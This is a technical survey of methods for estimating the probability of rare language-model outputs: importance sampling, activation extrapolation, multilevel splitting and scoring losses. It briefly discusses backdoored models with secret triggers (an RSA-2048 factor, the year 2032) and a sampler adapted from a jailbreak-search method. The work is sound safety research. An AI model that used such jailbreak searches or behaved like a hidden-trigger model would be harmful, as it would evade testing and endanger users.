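Methods that improve their proposal as they go can cause the problem themselves. Owen shows this with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the proposal towards the draws that came closest to the event. The event was that at least one of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6, which has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Either variable can exceed 6, so there are two equally probable regions. The sampler moved towards one of them, stayed there, and underestimated the probability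 by about half. When both variables had to exceed 6, there was only one region and the method worked.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave examples in which standard proposals do worse than naive sampling or even have infinite variance. In all their examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and their remedy is to give explicit weight to the less probable ways. Owen similarly recommends mixing several proposals, one for each known type of failure. He mentions an application to about 5,000 ways an electrical grid can fail, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

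A *defensive mixture* needs no list. The developer takes a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution, $\mathcal{D}$. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents infinite variance, but the draws are still unlikely to reach the missing half. In the two-way example, 90 of the 900 draws would come from $\mathcal{D}$, and the chance that any of them hits the second region is about 1 in 22,000.

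### Tilting each token separately

Wu and Hilton designed two proposals for their test case, in which the target event is that a chosen token $t$ gets the highest logit. The logit of $t$ on input $x$ is $M_t(x)$. An input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_k)$ has $k$ independent tokens, so $p(x) = p_1(x_1) \cdots p_k(x_k)$.

Their *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes how often each one appears:

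$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

Here $s_i(x_i)$ scores how much the token $x_i$ in position $i$ raises the target logit, and $T$ is a temperature, separate from the one used to generate replies. This is the same exponential formula as for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with the score in place of the reward and $T$ in place of the penalty's weight.

The effect of the temperature is clear when a position can hold any of 16 equally likely characters, one of which scores 2 points higher than the others.

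| Temperature $T$ | Probability of the favoured character | Weight factor if it appears | Weight factor if another appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.9993 | 0.063 | 1,380 |

The weight of the whole input is the product of these factors over all positions. At a high temperature, the proposal stays close to $\mathcal{D}$ and produces few hits. At a low temperature, it concentrates on a few inputs. Hits elsewhere are then very unlikely to be sampled and have very large weights, so the proposal can miss part of the event.

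The scores come from gradients. Represent each token as a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the target logit with respect to this list gives, for every token in the vocabulary, an approximate change in the logit if that token took the place of the current one. Wu and Hilton average this over inputs from the proposal:

$$s_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\left[\nabla_{x'} M_t(x')\right]_{i,\,x_i}$$

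The definition is circular, because the scores depend on $q$ and $q$ depends on the scores. ITGIS therefore refines them together.

1. Set all scores to zero, so that the first proposal is $\mathcal{D}$ itself.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and compute the gradient of the target logit on each.
3. Record the reweighted share of hits among these inputs as one estimate of $P$.
4. Add the new gradients to a moving average in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, and compute the next proposal from the result.
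5. Repeat until there are 256 batches, or 65,536 inputs, and average all the estimates.

Each batch gives an unbiased estimate, because the algorithm fixes the proposal before drawing the batch. But averaging the batches equally gives early ones as much influence as later, better ones. A hit in the first batch has an importance weight of 1 and adds $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to the final estimate, more than the largest probability in Wu and Hilton's test. For a token with a probability of $10^{-6}$, about one run in 3,900 has such a hit. Owen suggests weighting the $k$th batch by $\sqrt{k}$. Over a wide range of rates of improvement, the variance is then at most one eighth higher than with the best possible weights.

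ITGIS cannot represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton's example is a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of these tokens is one of 1,000 equally likely words and a match always causes the event, so $P = 0.001$. No word makes a match more likely than any other, so the scores are about equal and the proposal stays near $\mathcal{D}$. If the proposal shifts by chance towards "cat" in both positions, nearly every draw becomes a hit, with a weight of about $10^{-6}$. The estimate would then be a thousand times too low, because the proposal has covered only one of the 1,000 matching pairs.

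### Walking through whole inputs

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, using the target logit itself:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)\right]$$

$Z$ is the *normalising constant*, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If matching words raise the logit by 10 and $T = 1$, this proposal makes each matching pair about 22,000 times as probable as a mismatched one. About 96 per cent of its draws are hits, spread evenly over the matching pairs.

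Sampling from this $q$ is harder, since the tokens are no longer independent and computing $Z$ exactly would require running the model on every possible input. MHIS uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that doesn't require $Z$ and, in the long run, visits each input in proportion to $q(x)$. Each step changes at most one token.

1. Choose a position $i$ at random and compute the gradient $g$ of the target logit at that position.
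2. Draw a replacement token $x'_i$ with probability proportional to $p_i(x'_i)\exp(g_{x'_i}/T)$. Call the new input $x'$.
3. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, r)$, and otherwise stay at $x$ and count it again. The acceptance ratio is

$$r = \frac{p_i(x'_i)}{p_i(x_i)}\,\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x') - M_t(x)}{T}\right)\frac{\phi(x \mid x')}{\phi(x' \mid x)}$$

where $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The gradient predicts only roughly what a replacement will do. The acceptance ratio uses the actual logits before and after, so it corrects the errors in that prediction. Wu and Hilton adapted the second step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that finds jailbreak prompts. They note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler in this way, provided that someone can compute the weights. That condition rules out many successful searches. Redwood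 Research's contractors found failures within half an hour, but nobody can state the probability that a contractor would write a given passage.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each as a *burn-in*, because every walk starts from an ordinary random input, and recorded the next 2,048, giving 65,536 inputs in total. These are much less informative than independent draws, since each position in a 33-token input gets only about 62 proposed changes after the burn-in. The walk can also get stuck. To get from "cat cat" to "dog dog", it must pass through a mismatched pair, and a walk that proposed replacements uniformly would accept only about one such step in 22,000. Starting 32 walks in different places helps, but the number that end up in each region may depend on where they started rather than on the regions' probabilities.

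The weight of a recorded input is $Z\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$, so the final estimate does need $Z$. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same walk, using the identity $1/Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\exp(-M_t(x)/T)]$. (The last line of their published pseudocode prints the weight upside down.) Putting the two together gives

$$\hat P = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} \exp(-M_t(x)/T)}{\sum_{\text{all recorded inputs}} \exp(-M_t(x)/T)}$$

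Statisticians call this form *self-normalised* importance sampling. The walk must also spend time on inputs that don't cause the event, because if every recorded input were a hit, the ratio would be 1, however small the true probability. This could happen in the matching-words example if $T$ were 0.5, because only about one draw in 486,000 would be a mismatch. Owen shows that the best proposal for a self-normalised estimate of a rare event produces hits half the time. Even with that proposal, the relative error is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so an accuracy of 10 per cent takes at least 400 independent draws. Wu and Hilton report that the method of estimating $Z$ makes little difference in practice, since most of the error comes from other steps.

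Wu and Hilton chose the temperature by trying nine values between 0.2 and 5 for each method, model and input distribution. The best values ranged from 0.30 to 5 for ITGIS and from 0.67 to 3.34 for MHIS. To compare temperatures, they needed tokens whose true probabilities were known, so they used 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which take less computation to measure than the rarer ones in the main test. The best temperature for a fairly common token may not suit a very rare one, and they think that tuning on more and rarer tokens would moderately improve the results.

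Both methods did better than naive sampling in Wu and Hilton's benchmark but had trouble with the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran both methods on the same models and found that they often reached no triggering input, which makes the estimate exactly zero.

### Inputs that no search can find

Better search would reduce the number of zeros, but some events are beyond any practical search. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. If the inputs are random 512-bit strings, each output is produced by an average of $2^{256}$ of them, but finding one by trial and error would take about $2^{256}$ (roughly $10^{77}$) attempts. Gradients and random walks don't help, because changing a single input bit changes about half of the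 output bits, so small changes to the input don't move the output gradually toward the target.

Yet the probability is easy to state. If SHA-256 spreads its outputs evenly, each one has a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, whereas importance sampling would return zero. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 spreads its outputs evenly, but nobody has found a useful departure from this either.

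The difference between zero and $10^{-77}$ doesn't matter in practice, but the same argument applies to more common events. Suppose a model fails whenever the first 40 bits of the hash are all zero. The probability of failure is $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$, which means about one failure every three years at a billion queries a day. A search with 65,536 model runs has about a 1 in 17 million chance of finding a triggering input, so it would almost always give an estimate of zero. Someone who recognised the hash function in the model's computation could work out the correct probability without running the model.

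Ordinary language models are not hash functions, and gradients clearly give some guidance in the small ones that Wu and Hilton tested. The example proves only that estimating can be much easier than searching. This matters most for a model that fails on a specific secret input, such as Hubinger's model, which fails when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. If importance sampling gave an estimate of zero for such a model, that would not be evidence of safety.

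### Independent tokens and a single output token

The test case also simplifies the inputs by drawing each token independently, which produces text such as "is invent School not found from". A model's failure rate on such text may have little to do with its failure rate on real requests. ITGIS is defined only for independent tokens. MHIS doesn't require independence in principle, but it benefits from it, because replacing one token then changes only one factor of $p(x)$.

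The Alignment Research Center suggests drawing inputs from a second language model. One could still compute $p(x)$ as the product of that model's token probabilities, but replacing an early word would change the probability of every word after it, so each step of the walk would need extra runs of the second model. For real user requests, nobody knows $p(x)$, so the weight can't be computed. Parulekar and Liu count the need for exact input probabilities among the main drawbacks of these methods, and avoid it by sampling a model's activations instead of its inputs.

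When the event is a single target token at temperature 0, the search can follow that token's logit, which rises gradually as the input gets closer to causing the event. This guide is unusually clear but imperfect, because the token must have the highest logit, and an input can raise its logit while raising a competitor's further. When the event is defined by a yes-or-no detector run on a long reply, there may be no such quantity to follow. If the detector is another language model run on the finished text, its verdict has no useful gradient with respect to the prompt.

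Researchers have since applied related methods to whole replies, though usually for a single fixed prompt, where the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. Dorman and colleagues sample whole completions with Metropolis–Hastings, and Angell and colleagues reweight replies from a less safe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model and devotes more of the samples to unfinished replies that seem likely to lead to the event. These methods all still need to produce at least one example of the event.

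More advanced samplers already existed when Wu and Hilton did their work, including twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers a group of partial texts towards the desired ending. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that these samplers might have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS, but it didn't try them because it was more interested in methods that don't need a triggering input.

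## Estimating from activations

A rare output may depend on several conditions that are each common enough to observe on their own. Suppose a model fails only when two quantities it computes are both unusually large. If each is that large on one input in 30,000 and the two are independent, the model fails on about one input in 900 million. In a sample of 65,536 inputs, each quantity would be that large about twice, but there would almost certainly be no failures, so naive sampling, which uses only the outputs, would give an estimate of zero. Someone who recorded both quantities could multiply the frequencies of their large values and get $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$.

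*Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the activations or logits from ordinary inputs, then calculates the probability of the target event under that distribution. Wu and Hilton call such methods non-constructive because, unlike importance sampling, they do not require finding an input that causes the event.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester who doesn't know that 2032 is the trigger has no reason to mention it in a prompt. But the part of the network that detects the date may run on every input, and its activations may vary enough in testing to indicate how close ordinary inputs come to triggering the failure. If the activations don't vary, as may happen in a model that fails only when given the factors of RSA-2048, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

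The methods described here use only the logits or the last activations and treat the rest of the network as a source of samples. Other methods carry a distribution through all the layers.

### A bell curve for the logit gap

*Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD), which Wu and Hilton intended as a simple baseline, reduces each run of the model to one number, the gap between the target token's logit and the largest logit:

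$$\Delta(x) = M_t(x) - \max_i M_i(x)$$

The gap is negative on ordinary inputs and reaches zero when the model outputs $t$. The method has three steps.

1. Run the model on $n$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ and record the gap each time.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gaps.
3. Assume that the gaps follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with this mean and standard deviation, and take the share of the curve that lies above zero, which is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

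If the mean gap is $-12$ and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about $10^{-9}$. This estimate can be made even if none of the sampled gaps is near zero.

The estimate is very sensitive to the standard deviation $\sigma$. A value 10 per cent larger would raise the estimate about 25-fold, and one 10 per cent smaller would lower it about 75-fold. But sampling error adds little uncertainty if the gaps really follow a bell curve. In that case, 65,536 samples determine $\sigma$ to within about 0.3 per cent, and an error of that size changes the estimate by only about 10 per cent.

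The shape of the curve matters far more. The *Student-t* distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. Its tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation as in the example, the share above zero is $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$, about 290,000 times the share for the bell curve.

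Wu and Hilton replaced the exact tail formula with a similar one, the exponential of a quadratic in $\mu/\sigma$, and fitted its constants to target tokens whose probabilities they knew. This can correct some of the error in the tail's shape, but a developer would also need known probabilities to fit the constants.

### Recombining halves of activations

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) keeps the model's whole final activation $v$, from which the model computes its logits. It first *whitens* the activations. This means subtracting their mean $m$, then rotating and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated:

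$$u = A^{-1}(v - m), \qquad AA^\top = \Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The method then has four steps.

1. Run the model on $n$ inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ and whiten the final activations.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token, and call its direction $d$.
3. Split each whitened activation $u^{(i)}$ into a part $a^{(i)}$ along $d$ and a remainder $b^{(i)}$ perpendicular to it.
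4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives $n^2$ synthetic activations, and report the share that make the model output the target token.

In symbols, with $S$ for the set of activations at which $t$ has the highest logit,

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\left\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\right\}$$

In a made-up example with three samples, each remainder determines how far along $d$ an activation must lie for the model to output $t$.

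| Sample | Its part along $d$ | Part needed with its remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | at least 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | at least 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.8 | at least 4.0 |

None of the three inputs makes the model output $t$. But the part from sample 1 is large enough to produce $t$ when combined with the remainder from sample 2. This is the only one of the nine combinations that produces $t$, so the estimate is 1/9.

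With 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of model runs Wu and Hilton used for their reference values. The logits are linear in the final activation, so for any given remainder, the parts that make $t$ win form a single interval. A program can therefore sort the parts once and quickly count how many fall in each remainder's interval, without checking every combination.

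If the activations follow a bell curve in every direction, the vector in step 2 is the most probable activation that produces $t$. It must satisfy 48,261 conditions, one for each competing token. Parulekar and Liu found that the public code for this step treated some satisfied conditions as violated. Correcting this error improved QLD's estimates.

### How many samples QLD needs

QLD is most efficient when the part and the remainder contribute about equally to the event. Suppose the event happens when $A + B$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, where $A$ comes from the part along $d$ and $B$ from the remainder. Let both follow independent bell curves with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. Ignoring factors that vary slowly, the event has probability

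$$p \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}\right)$$

The largest of $n$ draws of $A$ is about $\sigma_A\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and the largest of $n$ draws of $B$ is about $\sigma_B\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. They almost always come from different inputs, so naive sampling never sees them together. QLD does combine them, and so reaches sums up to about $(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Setting this equal to $\tau$ gives the number of samples at which QLD can expect its first hits:

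$$n \approx p^{-(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)^2}$$

With an even split, the exponent is $-1/2$, so an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ requires about 32,000 samples instead of a billion, though a less even split requires more than 32,000.

| Ratio of the standard deviations | Samples needed | For $p = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $p^{-1/2}$ | 32,000 |
| 2 to 1 | $p^{-5/9}$ | 100,000 |
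| 3 to 1 | $p^{-5/8}$ | 420,000 |
| 10 to 1 | $p^{-0.83}$ | 33 million |
| One of them is zero | $p^{-1}$ | 1 billion |

Wu and Hilton's analysis also gives the exponents for the first two rows. Measuring the probability with a small relative error takes more samples than getting a first hit, as in naive sampling.

The choice of direction could cancel this advantage. If $t$ had only one competitor, the boundary of $S$ would be flat and the shortest vector would be perpendicular to it, so the remainder would not affect the outcome. QLD would then need as many samples as naive sampling. With 48,261 competitors, the remainder does matter, because it affects which of them $t$ still has to beat. But the outcome is not guaranteed to depend equally on the remainder and the component along that direction. Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying several others.

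### Uncorrelated but not independent

Recombining parts and remainders gives the right answer only if they are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. Whitening ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which rules out a linear relationship between them but not other kinds.

The difference can be very large for rare events. Suppose each of two quantities is zero on 999 in 1,000 inputs, and +10 or −10 with equal probability on the rest. The event happens when both are +10. If they are independent, its probability is $(1/2000)^2$, or $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

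Now suppose the two quantities are always non-zero on the same inputs, but their signs are unrelated. They are still uncorrelated, because their product is +100 as often as −100 and so averages to zero. But the event now happens on one input in 4,000, a thousand times more often. If the two are never non-zero on the same input, they are also uncorrelated, but the event never happens. QLD would give about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ in all three cases.

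QLD applies the *presumption of independence*, the practice of treating two quantities as independent until there is reason to think they are related. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) uses Sudoku to show how wrong this can be. A completed grid is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, but there are about $7 \times 10^{21}$. Counting exactly how many ways the blocks can be filled, and presuming independence only for the rows and columns, accounts for some of the dependence and raises the estimate to about 15,000, which is still far too low.

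More samples reduce the random error in QLD's count, but they don't make the parts and remainders more independent. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD mostly overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. They point out that language models' activations contain extreme outliers, whose structure can remain after whitening.

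### Multiplying larger probabilities

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a score $s$ that measures how close a case is to causing the event, with $s \ge 0$ when the event happens. Between ordinary cases and the event, one sets a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_K = 0$. A case that reaches one level must have reached all the lower ones, so with $L_0 = -\infty$

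$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\left(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\right)$$

Suppose one in ten ordinary cases reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine levels. The probability of the event is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times \cdots \times 0.1 = 0.1^9 = 10^{-9}$$

With 1,000 independent cases at each level, about 100 reach the next one, which gives each factor a relative error of about 9.5 per cent and the product of all nine an error of about 28 per cent. This takes 9,000 cases in total, while naive sampling would need about 12 billion for the same accuracy. However, errors in the same direction accumulate. If every factor is 10 per cent too high, the product is about 2.4 times the true value.

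It is hard to get 1,000 independent cases that have already reached a level. Splitting starts from the cases that reached it, copies them at random until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy with a random walk that never goes below the level. If the walk is too short, the copies stay close together, and the next factor is estimated from only a few substantially different cases.

Kahn and Harris published the method in 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks, including image classifiers, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They estimated the share of inputs that cause a failure, such as the share of slightly altered versions of an image that the classifier gets wrong. Their score was the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no input in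 some region causes a failure, which is often impractical for large networks and gives only a yes-or-no answer.

They set each level during the run at the score that a fixed share of the current cases reached. If the network never fails, the levels can keep approaching zero without reaching it. They therefore stopped the run when the running product fell below a chosen minimum, and reported zero. A reported zero means that the estimate was below that minimum, so the true probability may still be positive.

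The method needs a score that rises gradually. For a single token, the margin between logits provides one, but a harmful reply of several hundred tokens has no obvious equivalent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers using the probability that an unfinished reply will end in the event. Before the first token, that score is the probability we want to estimate. Training another model to predict it would require examples of the event, which ordinary sampling produces on average only once in $1/p$ attempts. The paper therefore uses a substitute score that need not rank every reply correctly.

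### Splitting in activation space

Webb and colleagues could change an image gradually by adjusting its pixels slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually because tokens are discrete. Parulekar and Liu avoided this problem by changing activations instead of inputs. Their method, *Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (GA-AMLS), is to their knowledge the first to apply splitting to a language model's activations.

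1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs and whiten the resulting activations, which can serve for every target token.
2. Choose 2,000 of these activations at random as starting points.
3. Score each point by the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.
4. Set the next level at the score that the top 40 per cent of points reach, or at zero if that score is above zero. Multiply the running estimate by the share of points that reach the level.
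5. Discard the points below the level and copy the others at random until there are 2,000 again.
6. Move each point with a random walk of 900 steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the level is zero.

A probability of $10^{-9}$ takes 23 levels. The first 22 each contribute a factor of 0.4, which gives about $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$, and the last contributes a factor of about 0.57. With 23 levels, the random walks propose about 40 million steps for one target token. On the two-layer model, an estimate took about seven minutes, compared with just over a second for QLD.

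The activations come from just before *LayerNorm*, an operation that rescales each vector to a standard size. After LayerNorm, the points could move only among vectors of that size.

The walk needs a formula for how probable each activation is. Parulekar and Liu supply one by assuming that every whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This is the *prior*, $\pi(u)$. From a point $u$, the walk proposes

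$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \ln \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, as MHIS does for inputs.

The gradient in this formula does not lead towards the target token. It leads towards more probable activations and so keeps the points close to what the model normally computes, while the rising levels push them towards the event. For each coordinate, the gradient is

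$$-\frac{6u}{5 + u^2}$$

At $u = 1$ this is $-1$, the same as for a standard bell curve. At $u = 10$ it is about $-0.57$, compared with $-10$ for the bell curve. The Student-t prior therefore allows a point to stay at an extreme value in one coordinate, which would be almost impossible under a bell curve.

### An answer about the fitted distribution

Let $a(x)$ be the whitened activation that the model computes on input $x$. The developer wants the first of these two probabilities, but GA-AMLS is designed to estimate the second:

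$$p_{\mathcal{D}} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(a(x)) \ge 0\right], \qquad p_\pi = \Pr_{u \sim \pi}\left[s(u) \ge 0\right]$$

With ideal random walks, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of $p_\pi$. But $p_\pi$ can be far from $p_{\mathcal{D}}$ if the prior doesn't match the model's real activations in the region that produces the target token, and running the method for longer doesn't reduce this difference.

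Only the mean and covariance in this prior come from the sampled activations. The prior uses the same Student-t shape for every coordinate. It also treats the coordinates as independent, which is another form of the assumption behind QLD. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this but argue that an explicit prior is at least easy to inspect and replace.

They used the two-layer model to test how much the shape matters, with 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. The table gives the share of tokens whose estimate was at least a thousand times too low when the inputs were strings of hexadecimal characters.

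| Prior | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the standard choice) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Bell curve | 92% |

Each of the 12 tokens accounts for about 8 per cent, so the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, though the difference between the first and last rows could not. On the other two input distributions, the shape of the prior made little difference. A version in which extreme values tend to occur together in several coordinates also removed the one severe underestimate, which suggests that the independence assumption causes some of the error.

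Short random walks are a less likely explanation. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, a point's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier value within tens of steps of a 900-step walk. Repeated runs for the same token also typically agreed to within about 25 per cent, even when they were all wrong by orders of magnitude, so agreement between runs is not evidence that an estimate is right.

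The final points may also be activations that no text could produce. Fitting the prior to real activations makes this less likely but does not prevent it. QLD's synthetic activations have the same problem, so an estimate from either method can include failures that could never happen.

Parulekar and Liu chose the prior by testing candidates on fairly common tokens, which is also how Wu and Hilton chose their temperatures. A prior that fits well at $10^{-5}$ may still have the wrong tail at $10^{-9}$, and a sample of 65,536 activations is unlikely to contain any from that far into the tail.

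## How the estimators compare, and how to score them

Wu and Hilton compared four estimators against reference probabilities measured for small language models. ITGIS and MHIS search for inputs that produce the target token and reweight them. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between logits, and QLD recombines parts of activations from different inputs. Parulekar and Liu later rescored ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the same benchmark and added GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Their ranking was very different from Wu and Hilton's.

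### The benchmark

The benchmark pairs each of the one-, two- and four-layer transformers with eight input distributions. These include random hexadecimal strings, screamed capitals, Python code, English words, Spanish text and prompts with a repeated pattern, such as "A for American R for Return". For each of the 24 combinations, Wu and Hilton randomly chose 256 target tokens from those with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ in the $2^{32}$ reference runs. Hexadecimal strings produced only 159 such tokens in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model, so they used all of them.

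Each method had about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs per estimate. With that many runs, naive sampling would produce a token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ in only about one estimate in 150.

The budgets were not quite equal. MHIS used 50% more runs because of its burn-in, and both search methods need gradients and a new set of runs for every target token, while QLD and GLD reuse one set of runs for all 256 tokens. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only at the end, to avoid tailoring the methods to the test. The results were similar on both sets.

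### A loss for very small numbers

Let $p$ be the true probability and $q$ the estimate. The squared error $(p-q)^2$ is useless here because the most common tokens dominate it. An estimate that is 10 per cent too high when $p = 10^{-5}$ has a squared error of $10^{-12}$, while one that is a hundred times too high when $p = 10^{-9}$ has a squared error of only about $10^{-14}$.

Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers:

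$$D(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

It is zero when the estimate is exact. The loss for a tenfold error depends on its direction:

- If the estimate is ten times too high, $p/q = 0.1$ and the loss is $0.1 + 2.30 - 1 = 1.40$.
- If the estimate is ten times too low, $p/q = 10$ and the loss is $10 - 2.30 - 1 = 6.70$.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the error. A thousandfold overestimate costs 5.9, and a thousandfold underestimate costs 992.

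The Itakura–Saito loss is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a developer minimizes the expected loss by reporting their actual expectation of the failure rate. Suppose they think the rate is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. Their best estimate is then $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the average of the two, which is also their probability that the next input causes a failure. The squared difference of the logarithms, a common alternative, is not proper, because its expected value in this example is lowest for an estimate of $10^{-7}$, which is fifty times smaller.

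### Correcting the estimates with known answers

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate $x$ before scoring it:

$$x \mapsto a x^c + b$$

The factor $a$ corrects a method that is always too high or too low by the same factor. The exponent $c$ corrects one whose error grows or shrinks steadily with rarity, and $b$ replaces the zeros with a small positive number. They chose the three constants to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To limit overfitting, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. (GLD has a fit of its own with a similar purpose.)

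The table gives the average losses after this correction. The constant guess is the best single number for all the tokens in a group. It represents naive sampling, which would nearly always return zero and so give every token the same corrected estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
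| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The methods that search for inputs did better than those that extrapolate from activations at every model size, and GLD barely improved on the constant guess. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because a larger model's output depends more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

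The averages hide large differences between input distributions. With the repeated-pattern prompts and the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30. With Spanish text, MHIS did worse than QLD at all three model sizes.

Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm, which is easier to interpret, and found the same overall pattern with a new fit. For the four-layer model, the typical (root-mean-square) error was a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess, so even with the correction, the best method was a modest improvement on guessing.

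### Scoring without the correction

Parulekar and Liu object that the fit requires the probabilities a developer is trying to estimate. Any benchmark needs known probabilities to score the estimates, but Wu and Hilton's procedure also uses them to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

Their alternative is the *Shifted-Power Bregman* (SPB) loss, which adds up the error between the true probability and the estimate:

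$$B(p,q) = \int_p^q \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Multiplying each token's loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$ before averaging makes a tenfold error count about equally at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. An optional second factor, $p^{-\gamma}$, gives rarer events more weight.

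With $\varepsilon$ set to zero, the weighted losses for a tenfold error are as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared relative error) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$ the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and at higher values it penalises underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu used it to score the methods' unadjusted estimates.

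| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha=1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha=1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha=1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha=2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha=2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

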